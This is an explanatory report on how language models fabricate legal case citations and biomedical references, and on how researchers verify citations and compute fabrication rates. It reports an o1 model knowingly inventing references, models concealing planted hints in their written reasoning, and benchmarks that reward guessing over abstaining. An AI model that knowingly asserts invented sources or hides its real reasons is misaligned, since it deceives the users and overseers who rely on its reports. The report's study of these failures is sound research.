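# Fabricated legal citations and biomedical references as checkable tests of model honesty

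## What is a fabricated citation, and how does it differ from a lie?

A fabricated citation is a citation to a court case, scientific paper or other source that does not exist. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce many of them, often when a user has only asked for a reference. Some have appeared in court filings and published scientific papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 fabricated citations that the detection company GPTZero had found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Three to five expert reviewers read each paper at NeurIPS.

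Anyone can look up a citation and find that it was invented. This shows that the model's statement was false, but many false statements are not lies, so an invented citation alone does not show that the model was dishonest.

### The parts of a case citation

American courts publish many of their decisions in numbered series of volumes that lawyers call reporters, and a case citation works as an address in those volumes. Here is a real one:

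*United States v. ISS Marine Services*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012)

The parties' names come first. "F. Supp. 2d" is the second series of the Federal Supplement, which carries decisions of the US district courts, the trial courts of the federal system (Dingledy, 2024, *How to Find a Case with the Citation*). The volume is 905, and the decision begins on page 121. The parentheses hold the court (the federal district court for the District of Columbia) and the year.

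And here is an invented one:

*Petersen v. Iran Air*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012)

ChatGPT produced the citation, and two lawyers submitted it to a federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca*. Castel traced its parts in his 2023 ruling. The volume, page, court and year all match a real decision, *ISS Marine*, and only the party names differ. ChatGPT had also generated an excerpt of the opinion, with a docket number (the court's own file number) that belongs to *Cummins-Allison Corp. v. Kappos*. The excerpt confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as precedent. ChatGPT may well have reproduced the *ISS Marine* citation from its training data with the wrong party names, though the citation alone isn't enough to confirm this.

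In other invented citations from the same filing, the parts fit together less well. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), purports to come from the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The address leads to *J.D. v. Azar* (2019), a decision by a different appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, in a suit against the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The *Varghese* text cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* at 516 F.3d 1237, but the real *Zicherman* is a Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217. It also cites *In re BDC 56 LLC* at 330 B.R. 466, but the real decision is at 330 F.3d 111. Both citations have the right name and volume number but the wrong reporter, page, court and year.

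### The parts of a biomedical reference

Besides authors, title, journal and year, many medical references include a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that links to the published document, and a PubMed identifier (PMID), the paper's number in the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical literature. Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023), in *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT for references on how the amino acid homocysteine affects bone. None of the five titles it gave existed, and every PMID belonged to an unrelated paper. The table shows one of the five references beside the real paper with that PMID.

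| Part | Real reference | Invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Grubb RL 3rd, Sundaram CP, Yan Y, and three others | Kallajoki M, et al. |
| Title | Use of titanium staples during upper tract laparoscopic reconstructive surgery: initial experience | Homocysteine and bone metabolism |
| Journal | J Urol | Osteoporos Int |
| Date | October 2002 | October 2002 |
| Volume and pages | 168(4 Pt 1):1366-9 | 13(10):822-7 |
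| DOI | 10.1097/01.ju.0000025337.09758.3c | none given |
| PMID | 12352394 | 12352394 |

The invented title is what a reader would hope to find, and the journal suits it. Even the PMID fits the date, because it belongs to a urology paper published in the same month. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes this as the general pattern, in which each field looks correct on its own but the combination matches no real publication.

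Some citations mix real and false details. One of the NeurIPS references names a real paper on testing reasoning in language models, but drops two of its authors, adds one who did not write it and gives the wrong conference. Ansari counts that as a hallucinated citation. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, call a reference fabricated only when its title matches no paper in their search of four bibliographic indexes. When one model gave the exact title of a published study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the PMID of an orthodontics paper, they recorded it as a partial match. The narrower definition seems better, because getting a real source's details wrong, even badly wrong, is different from inventing a source.

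### How a model writes a citation

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It is trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. To answer a question, it computes which tokens are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, without looking up a source at any step. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, gives the example of a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence that stops before the year. The context is enough for the model to supply "1776" from its training data. When the context is not enough, the model still produces a fluent continuation, which may be false.

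Citations are especially prone to fabrication. They follow a regular format, so a model learns early that a number follows "F. Supp. 2d" and that a court and a year follow the number. But which number goes with which parties is arbitrary. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) distinguishes facts that rules can settle from facts they cannot, and puts references in the second group. Someone who has never seen a particular citation cannot tell by reasoning whether it is genuine.

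Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this intuition into a bound on the errors of a base model, meaning a model that has gone through the first and largest stage of training (pretraining) and nothing after it:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and err_iiv is the same model's error rate when it is used to classify statements as valid or invalid ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements, which is tiny for citations because a case has one correct starting page and hundreds of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. So if a model cannot reliably tell true citations from false ones, it will also generate false ones, at a rate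 at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting them. For facts with no pattern behind them, a simpler bound is that the error rate should be at least the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An obscure district court order might appear in only one document, while a landmark ruling appears in thousands.

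Fabrication is still avoidable. A model that always answers "I don't know" never invents anything, and later training could teach a model to abstain, or decline to supply a citation, when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrication persists after this training because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while an abstention earns none, so guessing scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero.

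All of this concerns closed-book answering, where a model works only from what it learned in training. Topaz and colleagues tested their 26 models that way, with no web search. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study in neurocritical care, did the same with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the system first searches a database or the web, and the model then writes its answer from the documents found. If the search found the right document, the model can copy the correct citation from it. However, *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model connected to a database may still invent or corrupt bibliographic details while it processes the search results. A model that gives a false citation in a closed-book answer may never have had the facts, whereas a model using retrieval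 may have been given them.

### Hallucination, confabulation, accuracy and honesty

An invented citation is usually called a hallucination, a term that broadly covers any false or unsupported output that a model presents as fact. Researchers define the term in different ways. Kalai and colleagues use it to mean plausible falsehoods. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) uses it to mean fabricated text with little or no grounding in the training data. The paper gives the example of the myth that people use 10% of their brains. A model that repeats this myth is not hallucinating by the paper's definition, because the myth is widespread in the training data.

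Some people object to calling these outputs "hallucinations". Emsley (2023), the editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, argued that they are fabrications and falsifications. Both words also name kinds of scientific misconduct, where they suggest intent. In this report, "fabricated citation" means only that the cited source does not exist, and does not imply that the model intended to deceive.

"Confabulation" is a narrower term than "hallucination". Neurologists use it for patients who unknowingly fill gaps in memory with invented events. A model confabulates when it fills a gap in its knowledge with a plausible invention that it does not believe to be false. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff on a written exam. The comparison is close but inexact, because a bluffing student usually knows that the answer is a guess.

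*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy by comparing a model's belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing its statement with its belief. A model can therefore be well informed but dishonest, or ignorant but honest. A citation lookup compares only the statement with the truth, so it doesn't cleanly measure either accuracy or honesty. Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, so Ren and colleagues count an answer as a belief if the model gives it consistently to neutral questions, when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive.

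The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition of lying with four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person and intends that person to believe it is true. The statement itself can be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing he is somewhere else. The prisoner lied, even though the comrade turns out to be in the cemetery. Similarly, a model that believed a citation was invented but asserted it to convince a reader would be lying even if the case existed and the citation passed a lookup. A model that makes up a case for a user's novel at the user's request fabricates a citation but doesn't lie, because it doesn't intend the user to believe the case is real.

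### Three states behind one citation

Suppose a lawyer asks a model for authority on the jurisdiction of the federal courts, and the model cites *Petersen v. Iran Air*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012), as a real decision. The model could be in at least three states when it does this.

The model might believe that the case exists, perhaps because the false citation was in its training data. Ansari suspects something similar happened with one NeurIPS reference, to a nonexistent computer vision paper that had already appeared in the reference list of an early version of someone else's article. This is weak evidence at most, because two authors using similar chatbots could have received the same fabrication independently. Topaz and colleagues also found little sign of such copying. They gave models 50 passages that had carried a fabricated reference in print, and the models rarely reproduced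 any part of it. Still, a model that did believe the case existed would be inaccurate but honest, like a student who learned a wrong date from a bad textbook.

The model might also have no belief either way, in which case its statement is a confabulation. If asked again in a fresh conversation, it might give *Petersen* a different court or year. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (the real date is in autumn). Ren and colleagues record an inconsistent model as having no belief on the point and do not count its statement as a lie. Nor is it a lie under the strict definition, which requires a belief that the statement is false. It would be a lie under a looser wording that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, a statement by "one who does not believe it". The choice of wording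 matters a good deal if having no belief is the common case, as the account of guessing above suggests.

Finally, the model might believe that no such case exists and cite it anyway so that the lawyer will accept it. Only this is a lie in the strict sense. Some evidence suggests that models can come close to it. OpenAI's o1 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and for their safety report OpenAI (2024) used another model to screen about 100,000 responses together with that reasoning. The screen flagged 43 of them, or 0.04%, as "intentional hallucinations", where the reasoning contained evidence that the model knew it was making the information up. Most arose when a user wanted references and the model had no internet access to check them. In one example, the answer listed four papers although the reasoning suggested that the model knew it could not find any. OpenAI searched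 for the first, on X-ray optics, and did not find it. The screening model had been right on 92% of a small test set, so 43 is a rough count. It is also debatable whether the model in such cases knew that the information was false. In an online discussion, *why is o1 so deceptive*, one commenter probed the related model GPT-4o about a doubtful link that o1 had supplied and found that GPT-4o took the link to be real.

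The lawyer would read the same citation whichever of the three states the model was in. A search of the Federal Supplement establishes that *Petersen* does not exist, but not which state produced the citation. Asking the model helps little more. When one of the lawyers in *Mata* asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it said yes, but it could have given that answer in any of the three states. The question is how much a checked citation can reveal about the model's state, and what other evidence is needed to tell the three apart.

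## Why do citations make good material for measuring honesty?

Researchers study invented citations partly because, for many other kinds of statement, it is hard even to establish that they are false.

### Invented references as a fruit fly

Agrawal and colleagues proposed that language researchers treat invented references as a "model organism", a simple case to study closely in the hope that the lessons carry over to harder ones, much as biologists used the fruit fly to study heredity. They argued that a program can sort real references from invented ones more easily than it can classify other false statements. A paper's title also stays the same wherever it appears, and authors and publishers post it widely, so it has probably entered the training data of any large model. Researchers also already know how to look up a paper.

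To test the claim about automatic sorting, they drew 200 topics at random from a standard list of 543 computer science topics and asked each of six models for the titles of five existing references per topic, or 1,000 titles per model. A program searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and labelled it hallucinated if the search returned nothing. Four computer scientists then labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One agreed with the program on all 100, and the other three on 99 each. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree, was at least 0.98 between each expert and the program.

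This is about as high as agreement gets, but the experts had some help. Before they started, they settled how to label a few sample titles, because the label for a near miss is partly a matter of convention. For "Cryptography through quantum lenses: an insightful parody", they accepted a version that lacked only the word "an" and rejected one that lacked the whole subtitle. They also worked from web search results, as the program did. The exercise therefore shows that people and a program reach the same verdict from a search, but it is weaker evidence about papers that searches miss.

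### Case law as an answer key

Legal citations have a further advantage. American cases follow a standard scheme of parties, court, citation, opinion author and outcome, and databases already hold these details in tables. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, used the tables as an answer key. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts and wrote 14 kinds of question about them. For nine kinds the key held the answer, for example whether the case exists, which court decided it, or who wrote the majority opinion. The hallucination rate is then just the share of answers that differ from the key:

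rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[answer ≠ key]

N is the number of answers, and the bracketed term is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match.

No table held the answers to the other five kinds of question, such as what a case's central holding was. For these, Dahl and colleagues asked the model the same question twice and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers contradicted each other. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so a contradiction proves an error. But a model that repeats the same wrong answer passes. For instance, when asked what happened to a case after the Supreme Court ruled, GPT-3.5 tended to reply that the litigation had ended there, although many such cases go back to a lower court. The method therefore gives only a minimum for the error rate.

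### The properties that matter

Several things make citations convenient, and they don't always occur together.

One reason is that a citation is a single, separate claim. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that hallucination is hard to define and measure in responses containing several vague claims. A paragraph on whether a drug is safe might contain five claims or ten, depending on who counts them, and some could be half true. Citations are much easier to count. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, extracted 69,557 of them from the responses of ten models and used a program to compare each with three bibliographic databases, whereas grading that many paragraphs of drug advice would take a team of doctors years.

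Anyone can also check whether a cited work exists by searching public records. Those records existed before the model was asked, and a sceptical reader can repeat the search. But the records have gaps. A later web search found that 8 of the 75 citations Naser's program had classed as hallucinated were real.

The verdict on a citation barely depends on the grader's opinion, and the grader needs no training in law or medicine to reach it. A public record alone doesn't ensure this, since lawyers still argue over what the public text of a statute means. Partial matches require more judgment. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* used a program to sort citations into existing, fabricated and unresolved, then checked 100 by hand. The program was right about 97% of the citations it called existing and 88% of those it called fabricated, but only 43% of those it called unresolved.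 Many studies therefore have a middle group whose size depends on the researchers' rules.

Real users also ask for citations. Naser points to surveys in which a growing share of researchers use chatbots to draft literature reviews and compile reference lists. A test prompt can therefore be an ordinary request, such as one for five papers on heart failure, which needs no extra work to look realistic. This matters for honesty because a model might behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Ren and colleagues, whose MASK benchmark puts models under pressure to lie, avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company" for this reason.

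Naser also gave the models the same topics without requesting references, and found no citations in 3,030 responses. Naser concludes that the request induces fabrication, and that fabrication is not intrinsic to the models. That seems too strong, because a model that cites nothing has had no occasion to invent a citation, and Naser used a stricter program to detect citations in this condition than in the others. The result does show that citation tests measure what models do when someone asks for a source, which is also when people are likely to use a false one.

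Finally, the model can always answer honestly by declining. This option is the main reason the test bears on honesty, because if a model had to name a paper, an invented one would show only that it had no real one left to give. Two of the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested declined a substantial share of prompts, stating that they could not supply reliable bibliographic information.

Some models give false citation details even when told to leave out anything they are unsure of. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and told it to leave any field blank if it was unsure. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. The instruction was a little lopsided, since it allowed the model to omit a page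 number but still called for five papers.

Letting a model decline to answer is informative only if the scoring separates refusals from errors. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. Dahl and colleagues excluded refusals from their analysis, which did little harm because the models they tested rarely refused. With a more cautious model, excluding refusals would hide much of the behaviour that an honesty test is meant to measure.

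### Claims that are harder to check

Suppose a model tells a patient that she has a 30% chance of surviving for five years. Either outcome is consistent with that forecast, so to grade it, researchers would have to collect many patients who received the same figure, wait five years and see whether about 30% of them were alive. This is a test of calibration, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* explains with the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. The same paper notes that a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day is also calibrated. Similarly, a model could pass by quoting every patient the average survival rate for the disease, even if it had good reason to think that a particular patient's chances were worse. The test therefore can't establish whether the model was candid with any one patient.

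*Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI, suggests that evaluators compare a forecast with their own estimate based on past data. This avoids waiting to see whether the forecast comes true, but the verdict then depends on the evaluators' estimate.

For some legal questions, waiting wouldn't help either. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses *Snell*, an insurance dispute that turned on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". The judge, Kevin Newsom, consulted a language model about the word's ordinary meaning. The model gave an unqualified yes when asked about the trampoline, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. Both answers may be defensible, and the only fault may be how confidently the model gave them. By contrast, if a model gives two different starting pages for the same published decision, at least one is wrong.

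No register records ordinary meanings, so the answer can't be looked up. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that legal theorists disagree about how to establish ordinary meaning, and it takes no position on whether the concept is coherent. Ren and colleagues kept subjective and widely debated questions out of MASK, so even a test built around a model's beliefs relies on facts that someone can verify.

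A model's account of its own reasoning is even harder to check. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on questions with a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and the share in which their written reasoning acknowledged the hint depended on the classifier. A list of search patterns found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three language models raised this to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 as a single judge found one in 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first according to the panel and seventh according to Claude.

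Kappa between the panel's verdicts and Claude's ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 depending on the type of hint, compared with 0.98 or more for the paper titles. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of titles, because Agrawal's experts had agreed on their conventions, while Young's classifiers applied different standards. The patterns matched any mention of the hint, whereas Claude had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. But it is hard to say which standard is correct, because nobody has a record of the model's real reasons. *Truthful AI* makes a similar point about statements that a system makes about itself. Until there are reliable tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, evaluators have only indirect evidence, which will often be insufficient.

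### What a lookup leaves open

Agrawal and colleagues define hallucination as text that isn't grounded in the model's training data. By this definition, even a true statement can be a hallucination. Dahl and colleagues imagine a model trained only on *Pride and Prejudice*. If it correctly gave Voldemort's real name from the Harry Potter books, it would be hallucinating, because nothing in the novel supports the answer. Agrawal and colleagues couldn't see the training data, so they searched the web instead.

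For checking paper titles, the web is probably a good substitute for a model's training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that even papers nobody cites tend to appear on their authors' CVs and in several indexes. If a title appears nowhere on the web, it most likely wasn't in the training data either. An invented title is therefore stronger evidence that the model made something up than a myth, which it could have learned in training.

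A paper's existence is weak evidence of how well a model knows it. Niimi used citation counts as a rough measure of how often a paper appears in training data. Among the references that existed, those to more highly cited papers had more accurate details (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). Niimi places a turning point near 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 the model reproduced the records almost word for word. The study covered only one model and 100 references, all in computer science, so the thresholds may not hold elsewhere. Still, a model that garbles the details of a paper with 5,000 citations probably could have gotten them right, while a model that garbles those of a paper with 20 may not have been able to, and an existence check scores both the same.

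The larger problem is that a false citation shows an error but not necessarily dishonesty. *Truthful AI* proposes an intermediate standard, the "negligent falsehood", which is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, a post about research plans at OpenAI, Hilton explains that negligent falsehoods are harder to identify than falsehoods in general. But they are clearer evidence that a model failed to do what its developers wanted when it could have, because falsehoods in general are more likely to reflect a lack of ability.

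It seems fair to call a model negligent if it had a working search tool and didn't use it. When a model answers without looking anything up, whether it is negligent depends on whether it can tell references it made up from ones it remembers. Agrawal and colleagues tested this by questioning models about their own references.

MASK measures honesty more directly than citation tests do, but its labels are less reliable. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their automated pipeline matched their labels 86.4% of the time, compared with at least 99% for the paper titles in Agrawal's study.

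## How is a citation checked, and how do the checks become a rate?

To check a citation, a person or program finds it in a text, splits it into its parts, searches public records for the source, and compares the result with what the model wrote. A person then reviews the doubtful matches. The fabrication rate is the number of citations that fail, divided by some total. A mistake at any of these steps can look like a fabrication by the model.

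*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrected a mistake of this kind. The first version of the preprint reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models were "phantoms", meaning that the audit could not resolve them. İlter then rechecked the same papers with a better method and found that none of the 939 phantoms was fabricated. The second audit found 13 other fabrications among 9,012 checkable references, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first audit had extracted no citations.

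### Extracting the citation and splitting it up

İlter's first program read PDF files and recovered nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. It also sometimes copied the text after a DOI as part of the DOI, and a DOI with extra characters doesn't link to anything. The second audit read the papers' typesetting source files, where each reference is a separate entry.

Model output is easier to parse because researchers can ask for a particular layout. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* told its models to list the title, authors, venue, year and DOI of every reference. If the program still couldn't split a reference into these fields, it labelled the reference unresolved rather than fabricated.

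Legal citations are even more regular. The non-profit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. Its *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes how the project's software reads a citation. The software corrects "576 US 644" to "576 U.S. 644" and rejects "33 Umbrella 422" because no reporter has that name. A full citation can also include a pincite, the number of the exact page that supports the lawyer's point. In "997 F.2d 762, 767", the decision starts on page 762 and the pincite is 767. A checker has to separate these parts because any of them can be wrong while the others are right.

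### Searching for cases

CourtListener's lookup tool searches about 18.1 million citations by volume, reporter and page. It returns one code if it finds the case, another if the citation is well formed but missing from the database, and a third if several cases match. Because the tool doesn't search by name, the citation for the invented case *Petersen v. Iran Air*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121, would lead to a real case, *ISS Marine*. A checker must therefore compare the case names too, or it would pass the invented case.

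If CourtListener doesn't have a case, the case may still be real. Free Law Project collects opinions mainly by copying them from courts as they come out, and some courts publish directly on the site. But lawyers cite many decisions only by a number from Westlaw, a commercial database, such as "2004 WL 123456". Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, extracted 27,949 citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. CourtListener lacked 2,854 of them, or about 10%, and most of these were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. (Lexis is Westlaw's main competitor.)

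In LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), the reviewer gave a CourtListener-based checker a brief containing both real and made-up citations. The checker caught the made-up ones, but it showed the same "not found" message for real cases that had only a Westlaw number. It also rejected some real cases because the brief abbreviated a party's name.

Westlaw and Lexis are more complete but also have gaps. According to *Missing Decisions* (2021), in most federal circuits at least a quarter of the appeals that the courts report deciding on the merits appear in neither database. This probably matters less than it sounds, because a lawyer or a language model is unlikely to have come across a decision that is in no database.

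### Searching for papers

Topaz and colleagues searched four indexes for every title their models produced. PubMed covers biomedicine, so it misses much of what a medical paper might cite from other fields. Crossref holds the records that publishers deposit when they register a DOI, so it tends to miss works without one. OpenAlex is broader, and the researchers used it to find 548 real works outside the biomedical literature that they might have counted as fabricated if they had searched only PubMed. Google Scholar is broader still, but its records are less tidy.

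*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) accepts a reference if Google Scholar has a matching record or shows that several other works cite the same title. The second criterion allows old books and reports that have no page of their own to be accepted, but it would also accept an invented title that enough authors had copied from one another.

Searches can also fail for technical reasons. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) presents a checker that queries Semantic Scholar, a free index that limits requests. When a request is rejected, the checker receives no candidate matches and gives the citation a score of zero, as it would for an invented paper.

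Researchers differ in how they treat a failed search. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers classed every article they could not retrieve as fabricated. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit that used a similar rule. İlter's second audit never treated a failed lookup as proof that a work did not exist. Some references failed to match even before chatbots were in use, so *LLM hallucinations in the wild* takes that earlier share as a baseline and counts only the excess. This probably gives a better total, as long as the baseline would have stayed level without chatbots, but it can't show which references are fake.

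*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, applies a stricter test. It counts a reference as fabricated only if repeated manual searches fail and the reference also contains a demonstrably false detail. This seems the soundest rule for accusing anyone of fabrication, because an empty search may reflect a gap in the index. A PubMed number that belongs to a paper on orthodontics, or a page 121 that belongs to *ISS Marine*, is positive evidence that the citation is wrong.

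Checks can still miss fabricated citations. Of the 13 fabrications İlter reports, nine combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and two of those nine included the real work's correct identifier. Automated comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine.

### Comparing titles

Models often get a word or two of a title wrong, so a checker needs a rule for how close is close enough. Topaz and colleagues used a standard Python function that scores two titles as

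similarity = 2M / T

M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both titles. The function finds the longest run of characters that the titles share, then looks for further shared runs on either side of it. Identical titles score 1, and titles with nothing in common score 0.

Suppose a model cites "Vitamin D and bone loss" and the index contains "Vitamin D and bone mass". Each title has 23 characters, counting spaces. The first 19 and the last two match, so 42 of the 46 characters across both titles match, and the score is 42/46, or 0.91. Topaz and colleagues treated a score of 0.90 or higher as a candidate match, so this pair would pass, although the two papers could be quite different. They therefore reviewed every candidate by hand.

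Now suppose the real paper is "Vitamin D and bone loss in older women" and the model has dropped the last three words. All 23 characters of the model's title match, but the real title has 38, so the score is 46/61, or 0.75. This is below the cutoff, so a review of the candidates above the cutoff would miss the paper. Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that their method could misclassify a real paper if a model had heavily reworded its title.

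Two other checkers, *GhostCite* (2026) and *HalluCiteChecker* (2026), measure similarity by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other. They also use a cutoff of 0.9. *GhostCite* equates this to a difference of one or two words in a long title, but a one-word difference can be enough to make a short title fail.

Other programs combine several fields. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* uses the score

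s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

where t, a, y and v measure agreement on title, authors, year and venue. It labels a citation existing at 0.85 or above, fabricated below 0.60, and unresolved in between. A reference with a perfect title, year and venue but entirely wrong authors scores 0.80, so it is unresolved. When the researchers checked 35 unresolved citations by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained unclear. If the other unresolved citations divide in the same way, the fabrication rates across the study's models and prompts rise from between 16% and 55% to between 33% and 75%.

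The cutoff can affect the hallucination rate more than the choice of model does. Naser scored citations from 0 to 100 and classed anything below 80 as hallucinated. Claude Haiku 4.5 then had the worst rate of the ten models, at 56.8%. With a cutoff of 65, its rate falls to 22.8%, and Kimi K2.5 becomes the worst at 23.8%. The lower cutoff seems much more accurate for measuring whether the cited papers exist. GPT-4.1-mini, using web search, classified 71 of 75 sampled citations with scores from 65 to 79 as real. So most of the Claude Haiku 4.5 citations that the lower cutoff reclassifies are probably real papers with garbled details.

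Reviewing citations by hand also leaves some doubt. The two reviewers in the hypospadias study agreed on 80.9% of citations before they discussed their differences, a kappa of 0.70. They were sorting the citations into five categories, including vague mentions of clinical guidelines, which is harder than deciding whether a title exists.

### Five kinds of error in legal citations

A citation can be wrong even when the case exists. Liu and colleagues sorted the citation errors they found in court filings into five types. They then planted such errors in real briefs to build a set of test excerpts, LePhantomCite. The table lists the types roughly from easiest to hardest to check, with examples adapted from the test set.

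| Error | Original | Altered version | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 133 S. Ct. 1017 | 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | A citation database |
| Mismatched name | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338 | *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 | A citation database |
| Wrong page | 830 F.3d at 514 | 830 F.3d at 511 | The opinion, with the reporter's page numbers |
| Misquotation | "falls within those carve-outs" | "resides within those exclusions" | The text of the opinion |
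| Misrepresented content | Parole commissioners can be sued when they act under the D.C. Revitalization Act | Parole commissioners can be sued when they act under the Eighth Amendment | The text of the opinion, and legal judgment |

An existence check that also compares names can catch a nonexistent case or a mismatched name. Liu and colleagues point out in a blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, that catching the other errors requires the opinion itself, so those errors need a support check. Courts group the errors slightly differently, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They tend to treat fake cases and fake quotations as plain errors, and misstatements of what a real case decided as trickier.

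A wrong page number is hard to check because free databases often lack the page numbers of the official reporters, which come from commercial publishers. Someone without a Westlaw subscription may have the whole opinion and still not know where page 514 begins.

### Which errors count as fabrications?

In April 2026 Gabriel Gorenstein, a federal magistrate judge in New York, had to decide which citations were fabricated in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, where a lawyer had filed two briefs containing invented cases. He counted a citation as fabricated only if the case could not be found by name, or if it was not at the location the lawyer cited and also had nothing to do with the point it was cited for. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reproduces the ruling.

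A real case that supports the point but appears in a different volume or on a different page from the one cited does not count as fabricated, because the lawyer may have mistyped a number. An otherwise correct citation with the wrong case name does not count either. Gorenstein also excluded real cases on the right topic whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterized, although the ruling describes such citations as "grossly misleading".

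Allowing for typing errors is sensible. When Liu and colleagues ran an AI checker on briefs written before ChatGPT, it found more than ten human errors. One brief cited 216 F.3d 659 for a case that is at 276 F.3d 659. A program that looked up only the volume and page number would have reported a missing case or a different one.

Liu and colleagues used a broader rule when they tested eight ChatGPT models, counting any mismatch between name and address as a hallucination. Both rules suit their purposes, because a judge considering a penalty needs to be confident that the citation was made up, while researchers comparing models can tolerate some errors if they apply the same rule to every model. But rates based on different rules shouldn't be compared with each other.

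### Choosing the denominator

Suppose researchers give a model 100 prompts that ask for a reference. The model declines 40 times and invents a reference 12 times. The fabrication rate is 12% of all prompts, or 20% of the 60 the model answered.

Which model has the lower fabrication rate can depend on whether declined responses are counted. Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models and found that Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and fabricated a reference in 10.2% of all responses, the lowest rate of any model. Among the responses in which it gave an answer, the rate was 21.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0% of the time, so its rate was lower than Opus 4.8's when only answers are counted.

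The rate per answer is more relevant to a user who already has a reference. The rate per prompt has some appeal as a test of honesty because declining counts in the model's favor, but a model that always declines gets a perfect score, even on prompts it could have answered correctly. It is best to report both rates along with the share of prompts declined.

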